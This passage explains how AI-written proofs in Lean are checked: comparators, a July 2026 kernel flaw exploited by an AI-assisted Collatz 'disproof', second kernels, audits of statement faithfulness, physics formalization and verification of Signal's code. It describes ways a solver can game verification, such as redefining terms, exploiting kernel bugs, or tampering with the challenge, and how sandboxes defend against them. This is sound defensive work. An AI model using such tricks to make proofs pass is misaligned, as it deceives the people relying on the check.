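*ProofVMM* summarizes Buzzard's third question as whether the code proves exactly the target theorem, and Artificial Wasteland as whether it uses only the stated axioms. A comparator answers both. It starts from two files. The *challenge*, written by the person who wants the proof, contains the statement with `sorry` in place of a proof. The *solution* comes from whoever says they have proved it. Reservoir's *Comparator*, the documentation in Lean's package index, gives the procedure:

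1. Compile the challenge in a sandbox and export the result to a plain data format.
2. Compile and export the solution in the same way.
3. Confirm that the theorem's statement, and every definition it depends on, is the same in both exports.
4. Trace everything the proof uses and reject any axiom that is not on the permitted list.
5. Run the exported solution through Lean's kernel again, and through a second kernel if the user has asked for one.

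The user must not compile the solution before starting, because its code could alter the challenge file and change the question.

The third step checks the definitions used in the statement. In Mathlib, "m is the greatest element of S" means that m is in S and nothing in S is larger. Lwin (2026) warns in *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* that a solution could redefine the phrase to mean only that m is in S. The theorem would look the same, but "5 is the greatest element of {1, 2, …, 10}" would have an easy proof. DeepMind's checker compared only the text of the statement, whereas a comparator also compares the definitions and would reject the file.

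Lwin's results show how much the fourth step can change a score. In a test on 100 theorems about software, Claude Code proved all 100 by the benchmark's rules, but only 89 of the proofs used no axioms beyond Lean's standard three. The benchmark's rules are looser because the software projects contain lemmas with a `sorry` or another extra axiom. A module that receives one of the other 11 results needs a list of the extra axioms used in the proof.

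A comparator gives a weaker guarantee when the challenge leaves a definition for the solver to fill in. Suppose a solver must determine whether a conjecture is true by supplying an answer X and a proof that the conjecture holds exactly when X does. X is meant to be "true" or "false", but the solver can define it as the conjecture itself, which makes the proof trivial. The documentation therefore requires a further check of such answers, possibly by a person.

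For paper 194, a comparator could confirm only that the code proves Corollary 5.4. It takes the challenge file as given.

### What an accepted proof relies on

Lean's manual lists what a user must still assume after a comparator accepts a proof. These assumptions make up most of the trusted base, along with the computer and its operating system.

| Part of the trusted base | What has to be true of it | What lowers the risk |
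|---|---|---|
| Lean's logic and permitted axioms | they do not lead to a contradiction | a translation into set theory |
| Kernel | it rejects every invalid proof | other kernels |
| Statement and definitions | they mean what readers think they mean | review by somebody who knows the subject |
| Comparator | it compares the right things and reports the result correctly | a second program for the same job |
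| Isolation of the build | submitted code can't change the challenge or the checker | a sandbox or separate containers |

The first row is the least worrying. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) cites work from 1997 that translated a version of Lean's type theory into standard set theory with additional axioms about very large infinite sets. A contradiction in that version would therefore be a contradiction in the extended set theory. This result applies to the logic on paper, but the program that implements the logic turned out in July 2026 to have a flaw.

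### The kernel flaw of July 2026

The Collatz conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or multiply it by 3 and add 1 when it is odd, you eventually reach 1. Starting from 6, for example, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof", written with AI help, that contained no `sorry`. Lean accepted it, although it proved nothing about the conjecture.

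*Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026), by Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, traces the bug to the kernel's handling of certain data types defined in terms of themselves, such as a tree whose branches form a list of smaller trees. The kernel builds a helper type for these, and in some cases part of the original definition dropped out before the kernel had checked its type. A badly typed expression in that part could lead to a proof of the false proposition, from which any statement follows.

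Three days after Kumar's release, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the file to a short proof of the false proposition and reported it. Lean's developers proposed a repair within an hour, and new versions followed. An earlier stage of Lean rejects the bad expression, so ordinary Lean code could not have triggered the flaw by accident. A program had to bypass that stage and send the definition directly to the kernel. The Collatz file is the only proof de Moura names that exploited the flaw, and he attributes the flaw to a programming mistake, not to Lean's logic.

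Some people suggested banning programs that bypass the earlier stage. De Moura rejected the idea because an attacker could also write the compiled files directly. The kernel has to reject a bad definition wherever it comes from.

A comparator would not have helped by itself. According to Lean's release note (2026), the flaw "can be exploited even when using comparator", because the bad definition is still there after the export and the same kernel then reads it. An earlier July flaw, which Patrick Hulin found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, was easier to contain. According to Lean's note, it required a hostile program running in the same process as the kernel. A comparator prevents that by keeping the two apart.

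### What a second kernel adds

Buzzard's fourth question addresses a flaw that survives export. Nanoda, a separate kernel written in another programming language, did not have the first flaw that Kumar's file exploited. But a week-old copy of nanoda also accepted the file, because the file exploited a different flaw in nanoda that its developer had already fixed. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI model had seen the report of nanoda's flaw.

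Paulson (2026) concluded in *Why is it all in the kernel?* that second kernels had not yet proved useful. He knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught a false proof that a proof assistant's own kernel accepted. He compared storing whole proofs so that another program can recheck them to towing a spare car, which then breaks down too. He prefers Milner's approach, which keeps no proofs.

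De Moura's postmortem, published two days later, gives some evidence in favor of independent kernels. OpenAI had helped search the official kernel with an AI specialized in security, and the search found several more mistakes, all of which Nanoda caught. These mistakes were found by deliberate search, so they aren't the example Paulson asked for of an independent kernel stopping a false proof in actual use. But they show that the two kernels have mostly different weaknesses, so a forger has to find a flaw in each and exploit both in one file. The protection is smaller when one kernel copies the other's design. A third kernel, lean4lean, had the same flaw as the official one because that part of its code was ported from the official kernel.

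By October, Claude models had written a Lean kernel called con-leche and proved it consistent, under the supervision of the developer Joachim Breitner (De Moura, 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*). The proof shows that everything con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, so it can't accept a proof of a contradiction unless set theory is itself inconsistent. This rules out programming mistakes like the one behind the Collatz file.

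Con-leche still depends on the compiler that turns its code into a running program. Breitner therefore had an AI translate it into Rust and prove that the translation follows the same checking algorithm. Lean's compiler and Rust's are very unlikely to have exactly the same error. The checking is also circular, because the official kernel checked con-leche's consistency proof. But a false consistency proof would have to exploit a flaw in the official kernel to pass that check.

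One command now runs a project through all of these kernels, but the current method of exporting proofs to other kernels doesn't scale to the largest projects, which according to de Moura include Anthropic's Fermat proof. Breitner (2026) recounts in *Riemann con leche* that mathematicians used con-leche to check an AI-written Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis that appeared in November. He had not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a flaw in Lean without being asked to.

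### Two checkers on the same proofs

The comparator is also a program that could have faults, and one way to look for them is to run a different program on the same files. Adamczewski (2026) did this in *OEIS Open* while testing how many of 492 open conjectures language models can settle. The conjectures come from an online encyclopedia of whole-number sequences, and an earlier project had used a Gemini agent to state them in Lean. A model succeeds if it proves a conjecture or its negation.

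The agents could run any command in their own workspace, so they could have altered Lean, Mathlib or the statement file. Adamczewski split each attempt across three containers, which are isolated environments, and gave none of them network access:

- The agent works in the first, and only the text of its proof leaves it. Anything it has tampered with stays behind.
- The second holds a clean copy of Lean and compiles the proof. If the proof contains a hostile program, the program runs here, away from the final check.
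- The third receives the compiled proof and compares it with a trusted copy of the statement.

The final comparison uses SafeVerify, which predates the comparator. It too requires the same statement and definitions and no axioms beyond the standard three, and it runs the proof through the kernel again. According to its Reservoir page, SafeVerify rechecks only the submitted file, not the libraries it imports, so its result depends on the clean copy in the second container.

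Claude Opus 4.8 settled 147 of the conjectures according to SafeVerify. Adamczewski then ran all of the model's submissions through the comparator. It rejected the submissions on five of those conjectures, whose Lean statements had an unusual defect, and accepted submissions on two others that SafeVerify had rejected only because it ran out of time or memory. The comparator's total was therefore 144, including 142 that SafeVerify also accepted. Every disagreement came from a defective statement or a resource limit, which is reassuring about both programs, although they share Lean's kernel and would share its flaws.

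Neither program tests whether the Lean statements are faithful translations. The earlier project's reviewers found no mistranslations among the 44 conjectures its own system had settled. Adamczewski did no further review, and expects that some statements are wrong and that the wrong ones are easier to settle.

This tendency can make the error rate much higher among settled statements than among all statements. Suppose 25 of 500 statements are wrong, and models settle 80% of the wrong ones but only 27% of the correct ones. They would then settle 20 wrong statements and about 128 correct ones, so about 14% of the settled statements would be wrong, compared with 5% of all 500.

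### How often the statements are faithful

*Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) reports the audit that Prove2Me's developers cite for the figure of about 43%. The audit covers 314 statements that AI had written and proved in Lean. A program first sorted them by type. About 40% were *genuine*, meaning true arithmetic identities with some content, 33% were *structural*, such as true statements about divisors, and 23% were *trivial*, such as 12 = 12. One person then compared 45 examples with the original problems.

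All six genuine examples were faithful, and none of the six structural ones were. The structural statements were true but didn't answer the problem. For example, if a problem asks for the greatest common divisor of 12 and 18, proving that some number divides both doesn't answer it. The audit weighted the result for each type by how common the type was, which gave an overall faithfulness rate of 43%.

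That figure is uncertain because most of it depends on those 12 examples. If only 61% of genuine statements were faithful, there would still be a one in twenty chance of finding all six faithful, and the overall rate would be about 27%. If 39% of structural statements were faithful, there would be the same chance of finding none of six faithful, and the overall rate would be about 56%.

*Paper2Lean* (2026) reports a much better result for research papers. Four experts in mathematical optimization compared 494 proved items from 20 papers with their sources and found 473 faithful. The other 21 came from seven of the papers, and all 21 had passed Lean with no `sorry`. *Beyond Compilation* (2026) falls in between: a majority of the human reviewers judged 47 of 59 attempts faithful. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) found four of seven statements faithful. In one of the failures, the central definition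 was a `sorry`.

| Audit | What it covered | Who judged | Faithful |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* | 45 of 314 proved statements | one person | about 43%, after weighting |
| *Beyond Correctness* | 7 successful formalizations | one person | 4 (57%) |
| *Beyond Compilation* | 59 attempted formalizations | majority of reviewers | 47 (80%) |
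| *Paper2Lean* | 494 proved items from 20 papers | four experts | 473 (96%) |

The rows differ in their sources, models and standards of judgment, so no single row can be used to predict the rate for OpenAI's papers. *Paper2Lean* is probably the closest match because it also starts from whole papers, but its papers and judges come from one field.

Human judgment is also less firm than these counts suggest. In *Beyond Compilation*, a majority of the three reviewers confirmed 44 statements that a panel of AI models had approved, but all three agreed on only 32. A check in Lean later showed that one of the 44 was wrong. Unlike its source, the statement assumed that a sum converges in Lean's usual sense, which for real numbers requires the sum to converge even after every minus sign becomes a plus. The sum 1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + … converges to the logarithm of 2, but with only plus signs it grows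 without limit, so the Lean statement doesn't cover this series.

Programs can find another kind of error by trying to disprove each statement. *EUREKA* (Ganguly, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes a public service that returns a proof only after a comparator has accepted it. During tests, the service also disproved ten statements about software, one of which lacked a condition it needed. This method catches false statements, like the first Fermat example, but not true statements that are too weak.

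*What Has Actually Been Proved?* (2026) describes LeanTrail, which checks fidelity and proof separately, as Numina Fuse does. A language model judges whether a Lean statement matches a paper's theorem, and an ordinary program searches everything the theorem depends on for a `sorry`. The model may mistake a weak statement for a faithful one, but because it never receives the program's result, it can't cause an unproved theorem to be reported as proved.

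### Whether trusting Lean is an appeal to authority

The mathematician Benjamin Friedman believes theorems that Lean has verified, but calls this "basically an appeal to authority" in *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026). He follows Descartes in refusing to count a claim as known until he has examined it and convinced himself, so by this standard he doesn't yet know that OpenAI's results are true. He accepts that Lean mechanizes part of a mathematician's scepticism, but finds a certificate an unsatisfying substitute for human scepticism. He also objects that people treated the problems as solved on the day of the release. According to Constantin's *OpenAI maths release* (2026), OpenAI's own mathematical advisers described the release as "the beginning, not the completion".

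Someone who distrusts OpenAI can rerun the check by writing the challenge file themselves, compiling the proof on a different computer and using a kernel that OpenAI had no part in. They don't need access to the unreleased model that wrote the paper. An expert's assurance can't be tested this way, so relying on Lean is at least a different kind of trust from relying on a famous name.

But the reply covers only the last three of Buzzard's questions. Rerunning the proof check for the classification of finite simple groups would not show whether the 5,600 lines of definitions are right, and most people who cite the theorem will have to trust whoever eventually reads those definitions. A rerun also does not give Friedman the understanding he wants from a proof, although an agent that needs only the result can do without that understanding. More than half of OpenAI's papers have no Lean code to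 rerun, so somebody still has to read their proofs.

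## Checking units, assumptions and derivations in physics

Calculations in physics often leave out conditions that a theorem in pure mathematics would state. A physicist may write that a pendulum takes the same time for every swing, and expect readers to know that this holds only for small swings. An agent that receives the result needs that condition too. A formal interface for physics can therefore include quantities labelled with their dimensions, named physical assumptions, and a proof that the result follows from those assumptions.

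### Dimensions as types

A *dimension* is a kind of quantity, such as length or time, and a *unit* is a standard amount of it, such as a metre. In Lean a type can depend on a value, so one definition can cover quantities of every dimension. Here is a small version with only length and time:

```
structure Dim where
  length : ℤ
  time : ℤ

structure Quantity (d : Dim) where
  val : ℝ

def add {d : Dim} (x y : Quantity d) : Quantity d :=
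  ⟨x.val + y.val⟩
```

A dimension here is a pair of exponents. Length is (1, 0), time is (0, 1), and speed, which is length divided by time, is (1, −1). The function `add` takes two quantities of the same dimension `d`. If a module calls `add` on 3 metres and 2 seconds, no single `d` fits both, and Lean reports a type error before doing any arithmetic. Multiplication would accept any two dimensions and add their exponents, so a speed times a time is a length.

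A program that stores every length in one fixed unit, such as metres, can't detect that someone has entered a number in feet. Allen (2026), in *A Calculus for Units of Measure with Conversion*, gives each quantity a type that names its unit. Adding metres to feet is then an error until the programmer writes a conversion, even though both are lengths. A unit mix-up led to the loss of the Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999. Ground software reported thruster impulse in pound-seconds, while the interface specified newton-seconds.

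Conversion factors can also be wrong. Allen cites a weather model in which one equation converted grams to micrograms by multiplying by 10⁻⁶ instead of 10⁶. Allen's checker rejects declarations that contradict each other. For example, if a yard is declared as 3 feet and a foot as 0.3048 metres, the checker rejects a declaration that a yard is 0.9 metres, because 3 × 0.3048 is 0.9144. But it doesn't catch a wrong factor if no other declaration conflicts with it.

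### A missing factor of 2

A unit system can't detect a wrong pure number, such as the 48 in place of the 3 in the beam formula. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Lean4Physics*, present 200 physics theorems in Lean, and one of them shows how such a mistake can get into a proof. A body's position after t seconds is 3t² − 2t metres, and the task is to prove that its acceleration is 6 m/s² and its initial velocity is −2 m/s. Without the units and the less important assumptions, the theorem looks like this:

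```
theorem motion (a v₀ : ℝ)
    (law : ∀ t : ℝ, a * t ^ 2 / 2 + v₀ * t = 3 * t ^ 2 - 2 * t) :
    a = 6 ∧ v₀ = -2 := by
  have h1 := law 1
  have h2 := law 2
  constructor <;> linarith
```

The assumption `law` is that the textbook formula for constant acceleration, at²/2 + v₀t, gives the same position as 3t² − 2t at every time. The proof substitutes t = 1 and t = 2, which gives two equations for the two unknowns, a and v₀.

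If an agent leaves out the `/ 2`, the dimensions still match, because at² and at²/2 are both lengths. Lean will then accept a proof that the acceleration is 3 m/s², half the true value.

As with the beam formula, deriving the law would reveal the mistake, because constant acceleration implies the formula with the factor of 2 and nobody can prove the version without it.

Definitions need similar tests. *The Future of AI-assisted Physics* (Krippendorf, Sarra and Tooby-Smith, 2026) defines kinetic energy as ½mv² and proves that it is never negative. The same is true of mv², so this proof does not rule out a missing ½. A better test is to prove that the derivative of kinetic energy with respect to velocity is the momentum, mv, since mv² would give 2mv. Many physics projects accept a definition only after somebody has proved lemmas of this kind about it.

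Krippendorf and colleagues also warn about theorems that are named after a physical law but follow immediately from a definition. If the definition of a collision requires total momentum to be the same before and after, then the one-line proof of "conservation of momentum" only restates the definition.

### Where to put an assumption

A physical assumption can be a condition of one theorem or an axiom for the whole project. Krippendorf and colleagues recommend making it a condition. In their example, a particle is a record that contains a mass, a velocity and a proof that the mass is positive. A module that passes on a particle has to supply this proof, and the module that receives the particle can rely on the proof.

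Agents can use an axiom in any proof, which is dangerous when two of them start from different theories. Suppose one agent assumes that light has the same speed for every observer, and another assumes that velocities add. Each assumption suits some calculations, but they contradict each other, so if both are axioms, any agent can prove anything. Stating each assumption as a condition of the theorems that use it limits its effect to those theorems.

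### Lean4PHYS and its unit library

The 200 theorems are part of a project called Lean4PHYS, which also has a library, PhysLib. It builds on a unit system by the mathematician Terence Tao and covers the seven base units of the international system, with rules for arithmetic and derivatives. It treats mechanics in some detail and five other areas more briefly. (Physlib, with a small l, is a different and larger library, which a community of physicists maintains.)

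The theorems come from university textbooks and competition exercises. One expert wrote each Lean statement and at least two others checked it. Li and colleagues gave eight models 16 attempts at each theorem, first with PhysLib's code in the prompt and then without it. The table shows six of the models.

| Model | Kind | With PhysLib | Without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | general | 39.5% | 7.5% |
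| Claude Sonnet 4 | general | 34.5% | 2.0% |
| GPT-4o | general | 13.0% | 2.0% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | trained for Lean | 14.5% | 11.5% |
| Goedel-Prover-V2 | trained for Lean | 13.0% | 10.0% |
| Kimina-Prover | trained for Lean | 12.5% | 9.0% |

The eight models gained an average of 11.75 percentage points, but Gemini and Claude gained about 32 points each, while the models trained for Lean gained 3 or 3.5. The theorems use PhysLib's types in both conditions, so a model without the code had to write proofs about definitions it couldn't see. The experiment therefore shows how much a capable model benefits from reading the interface, which is useful but unsurprising.

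Gemini and Claude proved none of the 34 hardest competition problems, and Kimina-Prover proved three. The general models did much better on other problems. An anonymous conference version of the work, also called *Lean4Physics*, has slightly different scores. It reports that Gemini proved 22 theorems in thermodynamics and DeepSeek-Prover-V2 proved six. On a theorem that both proved, Gemini's proof was shorter and more direct.

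All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones would probably score much higher. By October 2026, Krippendorf and colleagues considered the latest general models, or agent systems built on them, more successful at proving theorems than specialized models that write a proof in one go. In this field, AI is now best at proving theorems that somebody has already stated, and still weaker at choosing definitions and organizing a library.

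### Ax-Prover

Ax-Prover (Breen, Del Tredici and colleagues, 2026) gives a general model the tools to work in Lean. It has three agents, each a language model with its own instructions. The *Orchestrator* receives a Lean statement without a proof and passes it to the *Prover*. When the Prover stops, the *Verifier* checks the file. If the Verifier finds an error, the Orchestrator describes it to the Prover, and this repeats until the proof passes or the attempts run out.

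The Prover first writes an outline of the proof in ordinary language. It then turns each step into a small Lean statement that ends in the placeholder `sorry`, and replaces the placeholders one at a time. Its tools let it compile the file, see what remains to be proved at a given line, and search the current version of Mathlib. On one set of hard problems, it made about 100 tool calls per theorem, including 37 edits and 31 requests for Lean's error messages.

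The Verifier can read and compile the file but can't change anything. It uses the same compiling tool as the Prover, and this second check is useful because the Prover sometimes stops while errors remain. The Verifier accepts a file that has no errors and no `sorry`. It doesn't compare the file with the original statement, so a system that exchanges claims between agents would also need a comparator.

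One of the quantum problems, for example, is to prove that the diagonal entries of a Hermitian matrix are real. In quantum mechanics, such matrices represent *observables*, the quantities that can be measured. A square matrix of complex numbers is *Hermitian* if swapping its rows and columns and reversing the sign of every imaginary part leaves it unchanged. Diagonal entries stay in place during the swap, so each must equal itself with the sign of its imaginary part reversed, which is possible only if that part is 0.

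Mathlib has no definition of an observable, so the file defines one as a record containing a matrix and a proof that the matrix is Hermitian. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 treated this proof as a different kind of object, and Claude Sonnet 4 on its own tried to rewrite an expression that wasn't there. Ax-Prover, which runs on the same Claude model, wrote the argument above in five short steps.

| Problems | Ax-Prover | Claude Sonnet 4 alone | DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | Kimina-Prover |
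|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (300) | 51% | 5% | 28% | 31% |
| Abstract algebra (100) | 64% | 8% | 24% | 13% |
| Quantum theory, easy | 100% | 54% | 88% | 72% |
| Quantum theory, intermediate | 92% | 18% | 48% | 34% |

Ax-Prover scores 96% overall on the 134 quantum problems. The four systems' overall scores can't all come from the same mix of easy and intermediate problems, so at least one figure is wrong, but Ax-Prover's lead is too large for this to matter much. A more serious problem is that the other systems had to write each proof in one go, while Ax-Prover was allowed up to 200 model calls over 25 minutes. The table shows that working with Lean's feedback is better than working without it, but not that three agents are better than one agent with the same tools.

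Ax-Prover, using a newer Claude model, solved 92 of the 660 problems (14%) in PutnamBench, a set taken from a university mathematics competition. Two systems that used far more computing time solved 72% and 51%.

Ax-Prover also pointed out that a claim it was asked to prove was false. The problem stated that four different primes, all below 10, add up to 190, but the only such primes are 2, 3, 5 and 7, which add up to 17. When the researchers replaced the claim with its negation, Ax-Prover proved the negation.

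A cryptographer then used it on a published theorem about the *branch number* of a matrix, which measures how well a cipher mixes its input. If w(x) is the number of nonzero entries in a vector x, the branch number of an n × n matrix M is the smallest value of w(x) + w(Mx) over all nonzero x. The theorem allows a computer to search only vectors with at most about n/2 nonzero entries, provided it also searches the inverse of M. If x has many nonzero entries but Mx has few, the search through the inverse finds the pair. If both have many, w(x) + w(Mx) exceeds n + 1, and the branch number is never that large.

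The published proof divides the vectors into groups and takes the smallest value in each group. While formalizing it, Ax-Prover found that some groups can be empty and so have no smallest value. This happens for the 2 × 2 identity matrix, for example, where Mx always has as many nonzero entries as x. The final version states the conditions the proof needs, and the theorem still holds. The work took two days on a laptop and produced about 2,000 lines of Lean.

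In a second project, physicists used Ax-Prover on a lemma from quantum cryptography. Two people who want to share a secret key test how close their particles are to a perfectly entangled state, and the lemma turns the result into a limit on what an eavesdropper can know. The proved lemma is now available for other security proofs.

### An error in the two-Higgs-doublet model

In the branch-number case, the published theorem was right but its proof had a gap. In March 2026, a formalization showed that a well-known theorem in particle physics was false (Tooby-Smith, 2026, *Formalizing the stability of the two Higgs doublet model potential into Lean*). Joseph Tooby-Smith, a maintainer of Physlib, had meant only to add some standard results to the library, and picked a paper he expected to be easy to formalize and probably correct.

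*Stability and Symmetry Breaking in the General Two-Higgs-Doublet Model*, published by Maniatis, von Manteuffel and colleagues in 2006, became a standard reference. The Higgs field gives elementary particles their mass. The standard theory has one Higgs doublet, a field with two complex components, and a popular extension adds a second. The *potential* V is the energy for each possible value of the two fields. It has to be *stable*, meaning that V never falls below some fixed number c, whatever the values of the fields. Otherwise, the fields could release energy forever.

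The 2006 paper rewrites V in terms of a number K, which measures the overall size of the fields and is never negative, and a vector k of length at most 1, which describes how the two fields relate to each other:

V = K·J₂(k) + K²·J₄(k).

J₂ and J₄ are functions that depend on the model's constants. The paper claims that V is stable exactly when, for every k, either J₄(k) is positive, or J₄(k) is 0 and J₂(k) is not negative.

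The claim sounds right if you hold k fixed and let K grow. If J₄ is positive, the K² term eventually outweighs the other, so V has a lowest value. If J₄ is 0 and J₂ is not negative, V never falls below 0. Each k therefore has its own floor. But stability needs one floor for all k together. Where J₂ is negative and J₄ is positive, the lowest value is

−J₂²/(4J₄),

and this can fall without limit as k changes.

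Tooby-Smith found a potential that meets the claimed condition but has no lower bound. In it, J₂ = k₂ and J₄ = (1 − k₁)², where k₁ and k₂ are the first two components of k. J₄ is 0 only if k₁ = 1. Because the length of k is at most 1, k₂ is then 0, so J₂ is also 0 and the claimed condition holds. Near that point, at k = (cos θ, −sin θ, 0) for a small angle θ, the lowest value of V is about −1/θ². This is about −100 when θ is 0.1 and −10,000 when θ is 0.01, so no constant c is a lower bound for V at every k.

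The Lean definition of stability requires one constant c that sets a lower bound for all values of the fields, so a separate lower bound for each k is not enough to prove stability. Failing to find a proof doesn't show that a claim is false, so Tooby-Smith also had Lean check the counterexample, by proving a theorem that some unstable potential meets the 2006 condition. He also proved a correct condition, which requires that J₄ is never negative and that there is one constant c for which J₂² ≤ 4cJ₄ wherever J₂ is negative.

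Maniatis and colleagues have since corrected the online version of their paper, adding the missing condition and restating their main theorem, which no longer settles the borderline case by itself. The error affects only potentials on the boundary between stable and unstable, and many physicists look only at the K² term, for which the paper's conclusions still hold. Tooby-Smith therefore doesn't expect much damage to later work.

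The researcher who found the error in the 2006 theorem by formalizing it in Lean is more worried about how many other physics papers would fail the same test. We can't estimate the rate from one paper, but he chose this one because it seemed unlikely to contain an error, so it is unlikely to be an unusually careless example. He wrote the Lean code without extensive use of AI, so the case is evidence for the checker and not for any team of agents. A team of agents that took the theorem from the literature as a trusted input would have passed the error on to every module that used it.

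### Agents that check one another without Lean

Hugging Face's *physics-intern* (2026) mentions Tooby-Smith's result as a success, but its developers argue that theoretical physics is "not formalized enough to rely on formal proof systems like Lean". Instead, the system has nine agent roles, and the agents check one another's work in ordinary language and with computer calculations.

A claim starts as a research question. One agent derives an answer or writes a program to calculate it, and the answer becomes a *working hypothesis*. A reviewer examines the evidence and marks the hypothesis as verified, refuted or inconclusive. A verified hypothesis becomes an *established result* once everything it depends on is also established. Periodically, a senior critic looks for contradictions among the results. If the critic attacks an established result, an adjudicator decides whether to demote it.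 The planner also keeps a list of tests that the final answer must pass, such as whether it has the right dimensions and behaves properly in extreme cases.

The developers illustrate this with a problem about errors in a quantum computer. A circuit stores two units of quantum information in four physical ones, and each operation has probability p of error. The model must find the *fidelity* F(p), the probability that a state that has passed the circuit's error check is correct. Gemini 3 Flash got this right in 2 of 40 attempts. Most of its answers were F(p) = 1, which would mean that no error ever gets past the check. The same model, run inside physics-intern, was right in all 20 attempts.

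The checkers also make mistakes. In one of those runs, the critic objected that the proposed formula gives about 6.78 at p = 15/16, which is impossible for a probability. The adjudicator recalculated the value and got about 0.25, which was enough to reject the objection and keep the result.

A simpler version, in which one manager writes the instructions for all the other agents, was right 85% of the time. When the model instead made several attempts, compared them and combined them into one answer, it was right 35% of the time. Most of the first attempts made the same mistake, so combining them preserved it.

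The full test, CritPt, has 70 research-level problems with secret answers.

| Model | Alone | With physics-intern |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 8.6% | 15.7% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 8.0% | 21.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 17.7% | 31.4% |

The best score, 31.4%, beat GPT 5.5 Pro's previous record of 30.6% by less than one problem. The improvement over each model alone is more convincing, because it appears in all three models. But about 48 of the 70 problems still ended without a correct answer, even though every established result had passed a review. In these runs, "verified" means that another agent found the evidence persuasive, so a module that relies on such a result takes a much larger risk than one that relies on a Lean proof.

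With Gemini 3.1 Pro, the critic challenged about 35 established results, and the adjudicator demoted about 60% of them. Because the answers are secret, Hugging Face can't say how many of the demotions were right. Being able to demote a result is still valuable, since DeepMind's first group of agents had no way to withdraw a false proof.

### Missing libraries, missing error bounds and nature

The objection from physics-intern's developers is mostly about missing libraries. Each of Ax-Prover's quantum files defines its own states and observables. Agents that write their own definitions in this way can't simply exchange theorems, because Lean treats two separately defined records as different types even if they have the same contents. A shared library removes this problem. Physlib, one such library, has a core that reviewers check carefully and a section, PhyslibAlpha, that accepts contributions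 after a lighter review. Progress is slow partly because physics papers rarely separate definitions from theorems, so somebody first has to work out what to formalize. More formalization work can supply the missing libraries.

Approximations need explicit error bounds as well as a library. For a pendulum, physicists replace sin θ with the angle θ. As an assumption in Lean, sin θ = θ is false for every angle except 0, so a theorem that relied on it would apply only to a pendulum that hangs still. A correct statement is that sin θ differs from θ by at most θ³/6 when θ is positive. For a swing of 0.2 radian, about 11 degrees, the error is less than 0.7% of θ.

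A small error in an equation can produce a large error in its solution. A pendulum that swings out to 0.2 radian takes about 0.25% longer per full swing than the small-angle approximation predicts. After 200 swings it is half a swing behind, at the opposite end from where the approximation puts it. Krippendorf and colleagues make the same point about neural networks that solve equations. A program can certify that a network's answer nearly satisfies the equation everywhere, but bounding the answer's distance from the true solution requires further assumptions. With those assumptions stated, the bound is a theorem that one agent can prove and another can use.

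No proof can establish that its assumptions describe nature. What Tooby-Smith proved about the two-Higgs-doublet model is true whether or not a second doublet exists. Similarly, ½mv² is never negative, but at half the speed of light it is about 19% below the kinetic energy that relativity predicts. Lean could check a bound on the difference between the two formulas, but the relativistic one is preferable because it agrees with experiments. Likewise, only a measurement could show that the beam's clamp turns.

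Formalization can at least connect a theory to its measurements more carefully. Krippendorf and colleagues suggest formalizing the model that links an experimental procedure to the quantity in the theory. A module that receives a measured mass would then also receive the assumptions behind it, such as a limit on the instrument's error, though someone in the laboratory would still have to calibrate the instrument.

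## Proving properties of Signal's code and other engineering work

A processor is easier to describe exactly than a clamp or a pendulum, because its designers decide what each instruction does and publish the rules. So a proof about a finished program needs fewer doubtful assumptions about the physical world. In November 2026, Google researchers released such a proof for part of Signal, a messaging app whose encryption method WhatsApp and Google Messages also use.

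*AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system whose agents, in four weeks, wrote about 6.5 million lines of Lean about libsignal, the library that contains Signal's own implementation of its protocol. The researchers call the results the first proofs to connect the security of a widely used cryptographic protocol with the unmodified code that implements it.

### What Signal's encryption has to do

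When two people exchange messages on Signal, their phones agree on secret keys and use them to encrypt the text, so it is unreadable on Signal's servers. The phones agree on the first keys through a handshake called PQXDH, which combines an older method with one designed to resist quantum computers. A procedure called the Triple Ratchet then keeps replacing the keys.

A simplified ratchet uses a function H that is easy to compute and practically impossible to reverse. The phones start with a key k₁, then compute k₂ = H(k₁) and k₃ = H(k₂), and delete each key after use. A thief who steals k₃ can't compute k₂ from it, so earlier messages stay secret, which cryptographers call *forward secrecy*. But the thief can compute k₄ = H(k₃) as easily as the phones can. For *post-compromise security*, the phones have to shut the thief out again by agreeing on a fresh secret s and computing k₄ from both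 k₃ and s.

The proofs cover both properties, as well as handshake secrecy and *authentication*, which means that a message comes from its apparent sender. VPNLab's *DeepMind AI formally verifies Signal's encryption code* (2026) reports ten theorems in total.

Earlier work on protocols like Signal's mostly covered only the design, but a sound design doesn't protect users if the code departs from it. Suppose each message carries a 16-byte tag that only someone with the key can compute, and the receiving phone is supposed to check all 16 bytes. If a bug makes it check only the first byte, a forger who guesses at random will succeed once in every 256 attempts on average.

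### Who wrote the specifications and who wrote the proofs

*Formal Verification of the Signal Protocol Using AI* (Schneier, 2026) quotes DeepMind's announcement, which describes how the work was divided. Researchers and several AI models first translated Signal's security goals into Lean, and human experts reviewed every specification. Agents running on Gemini Carbon then wrote the proofs without supervision.

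A proof counted only if Lean's kernel accepted it as a proof of the approved specification. DeepMind's run with 100 agents had lacked this test.

The specifications and the model of the processor take up about 26,000 lines, which is 0.4% of the whole. The rest is proof, which the kernel checks. The ratio is excellent, but 26,000 lines is still a lot to read carefully. It is more than four times the length of the definitions behind Axiom's classification of finite simple groups.

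The agents also audited the finished work and flagged about 1% of it for human review. If that means 1% of the 6.5 million lines, it is about 65,000 lines, more than twice the size of the trusted part. The audit is a useful extra check, but the human review of every specification matters more because it doesn't rely on the agents to identify their own possible mistakes.

### A model of the processor

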